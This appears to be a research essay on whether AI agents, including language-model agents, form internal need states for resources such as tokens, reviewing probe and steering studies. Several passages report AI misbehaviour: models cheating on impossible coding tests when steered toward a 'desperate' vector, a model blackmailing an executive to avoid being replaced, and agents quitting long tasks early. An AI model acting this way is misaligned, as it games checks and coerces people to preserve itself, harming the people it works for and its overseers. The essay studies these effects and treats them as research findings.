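Grimbly and colleagues wrote the attention rule by hand, in an agent that plans from explicit beliefs about its body and the world. The agent is a useful positive control for competing needs, but it isn't evidence that training would produce the same arrangement. One of their comparisons suggests that training might do so when the most urgent need changes. On easy maps, where hunger was nearly always the main problem, an agent that always attended to hunger survived as often as the flexible one, at 83%. When the more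 urgent need alternated between food and water, the flexible agent did better by 23.5 percentage points.

### What variety in training might change

The tie on the easy maps illustrates a general problem. An agent trained only in an orchard could learn to eat fruit when its food level is low through either a general hunger variable or a direct rule from low food to fruit. Both earn the same reward, so reinforcement learning doesn't favor the more general one. Finding only rules in such an agent is therefore weak evidence about what trained agents can develop.

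Johnston and Fusi's results suggest roughly how many tasks a network must learn before it forms a general representation. Their networks learned yes-or-no tasks that depended on five underlying quantities. A network trained on one task represented little besides the answer. With eight tasks, a decoder fitted on half of the range classified examples in the other half by which side of a new dividing line they fell on, with over 90% accuracy. With nine, a decoder for the quantities themselves reached an R² above 0.8.

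This happens because each of the network's answers is a weighted sum of the same internal activations, so training strengthens whatever the answers have in common. With P tasks and D quantities, that shared part has about as many dimensions as the smaller of P and D. When there are five quantities, two tasks leave three of them largely unsupported, whereas ten tasks have to draw on all five.

In the case closest to a set of context-bound rules, each task applied in only part of the range. The networks still formed general representations, but they needed 14 tasks to do so. When the tasks divided the range into blocks and labelled each block at random, the networks didn't form general representations, because learning one task didn't help with another. Networks trained by reinforcement learning needed about ten ordinary tasks to form general representations.

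For foragers, this suggests that the kind of variety matters more than the amount. Training in ten worlds with different ways of getting food gives an agent ten uses for its food level, whereas training in fifty orchards that differ only in wall colour gives it one. In all ten worlds, the agent needs to do whatever raises the level when it is low. However, Johnston and Fusi studied simple networks without memory, and they tested only what a decoder could read, not the effects of steering. Their results give a reason to expect a common record of the food level, but they don't show whether a common motive comes with it.

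Work on reward-seeking is relevant to that question by analogy. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more diverse training makes a network more likely to reason about how to get reward, instead of learning separate habits that happen to earn it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common, which could help test arguments like this one. If diverse training does favour strategies that work across environments, it might also favour a general hunger variable.

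An agent could pass every test above by planning for reward in general. If it has learned that starving ends its reward, it will look for food in every context and respond when its internal record of food is changed. Testing it in a world where running out of food does no harm, once it has had time to learn this, would help distinguish such planning from a need state. An agent that only plans for reward should stop seeking food there. One that keeps working for food when its level is low has a motive that no longer depends on expected reward, although an old habit would look the same unless the food comes from an unfamiliar source.

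To test the effect of variety, a researcher could train matched agents on one, three, ten and thirty ways of getting food, with the same total number of training steps, then give them all the same new dispenser. If the steering effect on the dispenser grows with the number of ways, variety produces a state that guides behavior across contexts. If the effect stays near zero even at thirty while the probe transfers increasingly well, variety only makes the representation more general, without making the agents use it to guide behavior at the new dispenser.

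## Applying the tests to language-model agents

A language-model agent works through a task by writing text, calling tools and reading what they return. It can run short of resources such as tokens, the words or fragments of words that make up its text. Users often limit how many tokens it may use on a task, and it can take in only a certain number at once, a limit known as the context window.

| Resource | What uses it up | What relieves a shortage |
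|---|---|---|
| Token budget | The text the model writes and, in many systems, the text it reads | Briefer work, or a larger budget |
| Room in the context window | The record of the job so far | Replacing old parts of the record with a summary |
| Time | Writing, and waiting for tools | Faster methods, or a later deadline |
| Money in a simulated business | Purchases and fees | More sales, lower costs, a loan |

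Somebody outside the model sets each limit. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, distinguish internal budgets, which the agent's computation uses up, from external ones, which its actions use up. In both cases, the amount left is a fact about the agent's situation, like the Doom forager's satiety. The length of the answer the model is about to write is different, because nobody imposes it and a long answer isn't a shortage of anything. A shortage depends on both the amount left and the amount the job still needs. An agent with 20,000 tokens left has plenty if the job needs 5,000 more, but is 10,000 short if it needs 30,000.

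Many of these agents can read their resource levels directly from their input. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) describes a tracker that shows the agent, at every round, how many calls to each tool it has used and how many remain. A probe would probably find those numbers as easily as a food level on a forager's display. The tracker also starts with advice on how to use tools at different budget levels, so an agent that conserves its calls may only be following written instructions.

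A model that isn't shown its resource level may not know it well enough to act on it. *Context Language Models* (2026) reports that models were poor at estimating how many tokens their context held when it was long, and that reminders of the true count helped. Lin and colleagues had five leading agents give upper and lower bounds on their remaining budget as they worked, and warn when they were unlikely to finish. The correlation between an agent's overall strength and how well it did this was only about 0.35.

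### A forecast of remaining length

The most thorough probing study concerns the length of the model's own output rather than an imposed limit. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to language models' activations to predict how many tokens remained in the answer. Their main experiments used three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. In two of the seven datasets, the model had to count up or down. The other five contained ordinary questions, such as school mathematics and trivia.

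They compared the probe with two simpler predictors. One always gives the median number of tokens remaining in the dataset. The other reads the activations once, at the end of the question, estimates the length of the whole answer and then counts down by one per token. This countdown is a strong version of the elapsed-time control. The average errors on school mathematics, in tokens, were:

| Predictor | Llama | Olmo | Mistral |
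|---|---|---|---|
| Always the median | 70.2 | 124.3 | 91.7 |
| Countdown from the end of the question | 44.0 | 94.5 | 82.9 |
| Probe at every token | 36.6 | 76.7 | 66.9 |

The probe beat the median in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. It beat the countdown by more than a token in 13 of them, roughly tied with it in two and did worse in five. In most cases, then, the activations during the answer contain information beyond an initial guess and a count of the tokens generated so far.

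As expected, probes trained on shuffled targets did worse. On Llama's mathematics answers, they were off by about 67 tokens, compared with 34.5 for the real probe in the same run. The wording of the question explains part of the probe's accuracy before the answer begins. A regression on the question's length and vocabulary achieved half of the probe's improvement over the median. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable because the models choose words partly at random. The lengths of ten answers to the same question typically differed from their median by 30 to 35 tokens.

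Transfer between datasets was uneven. Probes trained on ordinary questions did better than guessing the median on another dataset in 29 of 44 cases, but probes trained on counting did so in only 2 of 28. A probe trained on counting down failed even on counting up. This is probably because the latest number falls along with the remaining tokens when a model counts down, so a probe can succeed by reading that number. When the model counts up, the number rises as the remaining tokens fall. Some of the other failures may be less serious, because average error penalises a probe that is too high by a constant amount, even if it tracks the changes correctly. Correlations would show how many failures were due to such an offset.

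*Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found a similar loss of accuracy on unfamiliar data. Its best probe for one model placed a token in the correct tenth of a reasoning trace 35.9% of the time on familiar data and 21.2% on unfamiliar data. Guessing would be correct 10% of the time.

Unlike the countdown, the probe's estimate can rise. Merzouk and colleagues measured how the estimate changed when Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, wrote "Wait", which often introduces a correction. Over 55 occurrences, the estimate rose by an average of 72.8 tokens in a single step, whereas it fell by 0.7 at matched positions in other answers. "Wait" had the largest average rise of 7,938 kinds of token.

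The probe may have learned to add about 70 tokens when it detects the word "Wait", which usually comes before a lot of further text. The increase therefore doesn't establish that the model had noticed a mistake and revised its forecast. Nearly all of the occurrences were in answers where the probe was inaccurate. In one example, its estimate rose from 71 to 277 when about 800 tokens remained. A better test would compare occurrences of "Wait" that lead to long corrections with those that lead to short ones. If the size of the jump predicts the length of the correction, the probe is detecting more than the word.

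The researchers also steered Llama by adding the probe's weights to its activations. At layer 24, the strongest steering they considered usable shortened answers to 65% of their normal length on average, and steering equally strongly in the opposite direction lengthened them to 121%. They chose this layer after trying three, and steering at the other two had erratic effects. At layer 16, even weak steering towards longer answers made 67% of them reach the cap of 1,024 tokens. The researchers did not test random directions or check whether the steered answers were correct.

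Two other studies make it more plausible that models have usable directions for reasoning length. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) predicted the number of reasoning tokens from activations on the question alone, and found directions that changed this number. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) steered models towards or away from ending their reasoning. Weak steering changed the length with little effect on accuracy, but strong steering made the models repeat themselves, so longer output under steering can be a sign of damage.

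Remaining length is a tracked quantity by the standards used for foragers, and steering along its direction changes the model's behaviour. Merzouk and colleagues rightly say that this doesn't show that an unsteered model uses the forecast. More importantly for need states, the model had no deficit to relieve. The prompts mentioned no limit, and the researchers excluded every answer that reached the cap, which were the only ones where the model ran out of tokens. On the dataset of long reasoning problems, this removed 31% to 37.5% of Llama's answers.

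A follow-up could give the same model short and long jobs, each with a small or a large stated budget. Only the long job with the small budget would need more than its budget. A probe for the shortfall should respond only to that combination. A probe for remaining length would respond to both long jobs, and a probe for the budget would respond to both jobs with small budgets.

### Information that doesn't reach the choice

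Even a successful probe for the shortfall might not help explain how the agent uses its tokens. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studied a similar gap between what can be decoded from a model and how it acts, using games where a player has to infer something hidden. In the simplest game, the model repeatedly chose action A or B against an opponent that picked A with a fixed but unknown probability. The prompt gave the payoffs and the full history of play.

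The researchers trained linear probes to read the opponent's strategy, or another hidden fact, from the activations just before the model acted, and also asked the model directly. The probes were more accurate than the model's stated answers in four of five comparisons, which covered three kinds of game. Yet the models made poor use of this information when choosing their actions. A program that read the opponent's strategy from the activations and chose the best reply would have earned more than the model in about 95% of the repeated games. Llama 3.1 70B achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement over random play.

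This comparison somewhat favors the probe, which was trained on the true strategies of many opponents. The probe may also have done some of the inference itself, because a linear predictor given only the game history predicted the opponent's strategy nearly as well. But the models had the same history in their prompts and still played badly. They also had to reply with a single letter, so they could not work through the decision in writing.

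Steering had a modest effect. In the repeated games, pushing the activations towards a different opponent strategy moved the model's play towards the appropriate response in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In the poker game, one model stayed near chance. Sobotka and colleagues steered with the probe's own weights, which often work poorly, so the method may partly explain the weak effect. The lost payoffs are stronger evidence because measuring them required no steering.

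Writing the decoded beliefs into the prompt changed the models' choices a great deal, but the models did not consistently earn more. Displaying a budget could similarly change how an agent uses its tokens without helping it use them better. A study of budgets should therefore measure what the agent does with its tokens as well as whether it can report how many are left.

### Stopping early near a limit

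Developers have already seen agents change their behaviour near a limit. Anthropic reports that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model began wrapping up long coding jobs too soon as it approached what it estimated to be the end of its context window. People call this "context anxiety", but the name describes the behaviour and shouldn't count as evidence of an emotion.

Anthropic tried compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the record with a summary so that the same agent can continue. This wasn't enough for Sonnet 4.5. Clearing the context entirely and starting a fresh agent with notes from the old one worked better. Compaction frees up room, so it should have stopped the early finishes if a need for room had caused them. Perhaps the model couldn't tell how much room it had gained, or perhaps the summary still showed that the job had been going on for a long time. Showing the model the true amount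 of free room after compaction would help distinguish these explanations.

According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the behaviour disappeared when the company ran Claude Opus 4.5 with the same surrounding software. The limit still existed, so a limit alone isn't enough to produce the behaviour.

In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem using the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 12 disks need 4,095. Six models attempted 270 puzzles that the researchers judged would fit within the models' token limits. A panel of other language models then searched the written reasoning for complaints that the task was too long or beyond the model's capacity.

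The researchers attributed 73.4% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures to giving up in this way, along with 66.3% of DeepSeek R1's and 5.1% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. The figure for Sonnet 4.5 was only 10.7%, even though its tendency to finish early had caused Anthropic a lot of trouble in coding. The two measures are different, but a single strong state that affected the model in every context would probably have produced a higher figure.

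After each attempt, the researchers asked the model how many tokens its solution had taken. Models that had complained overestimated by about 24%, and the others underestimated by 19%. Igbinedion and colleagues suggest that overestimating token use leads models to give up. That may be right, but an estimate made afterwards can't show what the model had predicted before it gave up.

Complaints were also associated with accuracy 15.3 percentage points lower, after controlling for the model and the number of disks. When a complaining model reached a correct answer, it used 54% more tokens. A need for tokens should have made it use fewer. The model may have already been struggling, which led it both to complain and to write a longer answer.

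The researchers then fine-tuned a smaller model on correct solutions that contained no complaints. On seven-disk puzzles, complaints fell from 63% of attempts to 34%. Accuracy on five-disk puzzles rose from 76.7% to 83.3%, but fell to 46.7% in a model trained on all correct solutions, including those with complaints. The fine-tuning evidently changed more than the model's wording. However, the researchers detected the behaviour only from what the model wrote, so the training could also have taught it to stop mentioning a shortage that still affects it. Probing the activations before and after fine-tuning would help check this.

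More recent models still differ widely. Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026), in *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, let four models decide when to compact their own records. In tests with a 64,000-token limit, the software warned each model when its context was nearly full. Claude Opus 5.5 usually responded by giving its final answer, so it no longer needed more room, while the other three mostly compacted and carried on. Compaction is the closest thing here to eating, since it restores the resource.

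After the researchers removed an instruction to consider compacting only when the context was 85% full, Opus first compacted at a median of 16% full, with more than 100,000 of its 128,000 tokens still free. Kimi K3's first compaction moved from about 84% to 29%. Scarcity can't explain compaction this early. Devoto and colleagues point out that Kimi's developers penalised overly long runs during training, which may have taught the model to keep its context short whether or not space was running out.

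Varying the limit would help test that explanation. A model with a habit of keeping its record short should compact at about the same number of tokens whether the limit is 128,000 or 512,000. If it responds to the remaining room, it should wait longer when the limit is larger. In either case, a researcher would need to change the model's internal estimate of remaining room and see whether it compacted sooner or later.

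### The "desperate" vector

One study connects a token budget with activations that affect behaviour. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for directions corresponding to 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They obtained each direction, or emotion vector, as follows:

1. The model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics about a character feeling the emotion. The prompt forbade the emotion word and its direct synonyms.
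2. The researchers averaged the model's activations over each story, starting at the 50th token, and then over all the stories for that emotion.
3. They subtracted the average across all the emotions.
4. They removed the main directions in which activations varied on emotionally neutral dialogues, to reduce the influence of unrelated features.

This method is a version of the difference in averages. The vectors responded to more than emotional words. For example, in messages about taking a painkiller that differed only in the dose, activation of the "terrified" vector was higher when the dose was dangerous.

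In the budget case, Claude was writing software. It wrote in its reasoning that it had used 501,000 tokens and needed "to be efficient", with work still to do. At this point, activation of the "desperate" vector rose and activation of the "happy" vector fell. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the model associates token limits with negative reactions by the Assistant, the character whose lines it writes.

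This is only one example, and the researchers chose their cases from transcripts that ranked highest for particular vectors, so it doesn't show how often a low budget has this effect or whether the vector's activation rises further as the budget shrinks. The model had also just written the number of tokens used, so the effect didn't require a hidden estimate of the budget. The researchers didn't steer the vector in this session to test whether the model would save tokens.

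The researchers did steer emotion vectors in other experiments, with large effects. In one, the model chose between pairs of 64 activities, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, these changes would move an activity's win rate from 50% to about 77% and 15%, respectively. But the researchers steered only the words describing certain activities, so they may have changed how attractive those options looked without changing any general state of the model. The maze experiments are open to a similar doubt.

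The coding experiment is closer to a test of motivation. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. One required a function that summed a list of numbers faster than was possible. The model could say that the tests were unreasonable or cheat, for instance by checking the first ten numbers for a regular pattern and using a shortcut formula for the whole list.

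| Vector | Cheating when steered away from it | Cheating when steered towards it |
|---|---|---|
| Desperate | About 5% | About 70% |
| Calm | About 65% | About 10% |

These figures are averages over the seven tasks at the strongest settings, where the steering vector was a tenth of the usual size of the activations. In the list-adding task, the unsteered model cheated 30% of the time. Steering towards "desperate" at half the maximum strength raised this to 100%, and steering away from it at the same strength lowered it to 0%. In the example with the added "desperate" vector, the model's writing showed no obvious sign of emotion, so counting complaints, as Igbinedion and colleagues did, could miss a state of this kind.

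The same vector also affected blackmail. In a test where an earlier version of the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, it did so 22% of the time without steering and 72% of the time with moderate steering towards "desperate". Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the increase.

The vector has graded effects on several behaviours in different settings, which is more than anyone has shown for a trained forager's representation of its food level. It seems to make the model more willing to take extreme measures against whatever problem the text presents. But it doesn't represent a need for tokens, since cheating on an impossible test doesn't restore a token budget, even if it completes the task, and blackmail is unrelated to the budget.

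### A need or a portrayed reaction

Several of Sofroniew and colleagues' own findings count against reading the vector as a need of the agent. The vectors mostly follow the emotion that matters for the next few words. The researchers also trained a separate probe to find a speaker's lasting emotional state. It did well on their constructed dialogues, but on ordinary documents it responded only weakly and to passages with little emotional content. A lasting state could still exist in a form the probe missed.

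The model also uses similar vectors for the emotions of any speaker, whether the user, the Assistant or an invented person. These vectors seem to come largely from human writing. The model already had a similar pattern of emotion activity before the training that turned it into an assistant. The correlation between the patterns before and after that training was 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on difficult ones.

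*World Properties without World Models* (2026) questions how much the vectors represent. It repeated the story method using fixed word vectors, which record only which words tend to appear together. These word vectors reproduced most of the evidence that emotion concepts can be decoded, even when the stories never named the emotion. This weakens the argument from decoding, but it doesn't explain why steering affects Claude's choices.

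People in stories and forum posts often become desperate when time or money is running out. A model trained on such text could easily give the Assistant the same reaction to a shrinking token budget. This is the better-supported explanation of the budget case, but it doesn't make the reaction harmless or rule out a need state. Claude acts by writing what the Assistant says and does, so if the portrayed reaction changed how the Assistant responded to every token shortage, it would function as a need.

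Researchers could start by changing only the stated limit in the same session. An agent that has used 501,000 tokens has little room left under a limit of 550,000 but plenty under a limit of 5 million. If the "desperate" vector rises equally in both cases, it is responding to the large number or the phrase about efficiency. Researchers should also put the same two limits into a story about somebody else's software project. A similar rise there would suggest that the vector represents a general concept of being under pressure.

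The next step would be to hold activation along the "desperate" vector at its level from the ample-budget session while the budget is actually low. The agent should have several ways to respond, such as making fewer tool calls, summarising its record or asking for more tokens. It should also have a new option that it learned about while its budget was ample, perhaps a tool that gives it tokens for doing a small chore.

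| Result with the budget low and the vector held down | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The agent saves and seeks tokens as much as before | Something other than the "desperate" vector drives this behaviour |
| It stops doing so across all the options | The emotional reaction carries the effect of the shortage, so it may be both a portrayal and a need state |
| It stops cheating but keeps saving tokens | Desperation and thrift have separate causes |

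The reverse test raises the "desperate" vector while the budget is ample. If the agent starts to cheat but doesn't try to earn tokens, the vector represents pressure in general. To look for something more specific, the researchers would compare matched sessions with low and ample budgets, take the difference in activations and remove the part that lies along "desperate". They would then steer with the remainder and check whether the agent uses the new tool, which would show whether the model has a separate variable for needing tokens.

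A model could pass even that test by imitating how people behave when they are short of something. To reduce the role of imitation, researchers could train copies of the model on tasks that depend on an invented resource with a meaningless name, and vary whether running out does any harm. If only the copies harmed by running out learn to seek the resource in new ways when it is low, reinforcement training has taught them something they did not learn from human writing alone.
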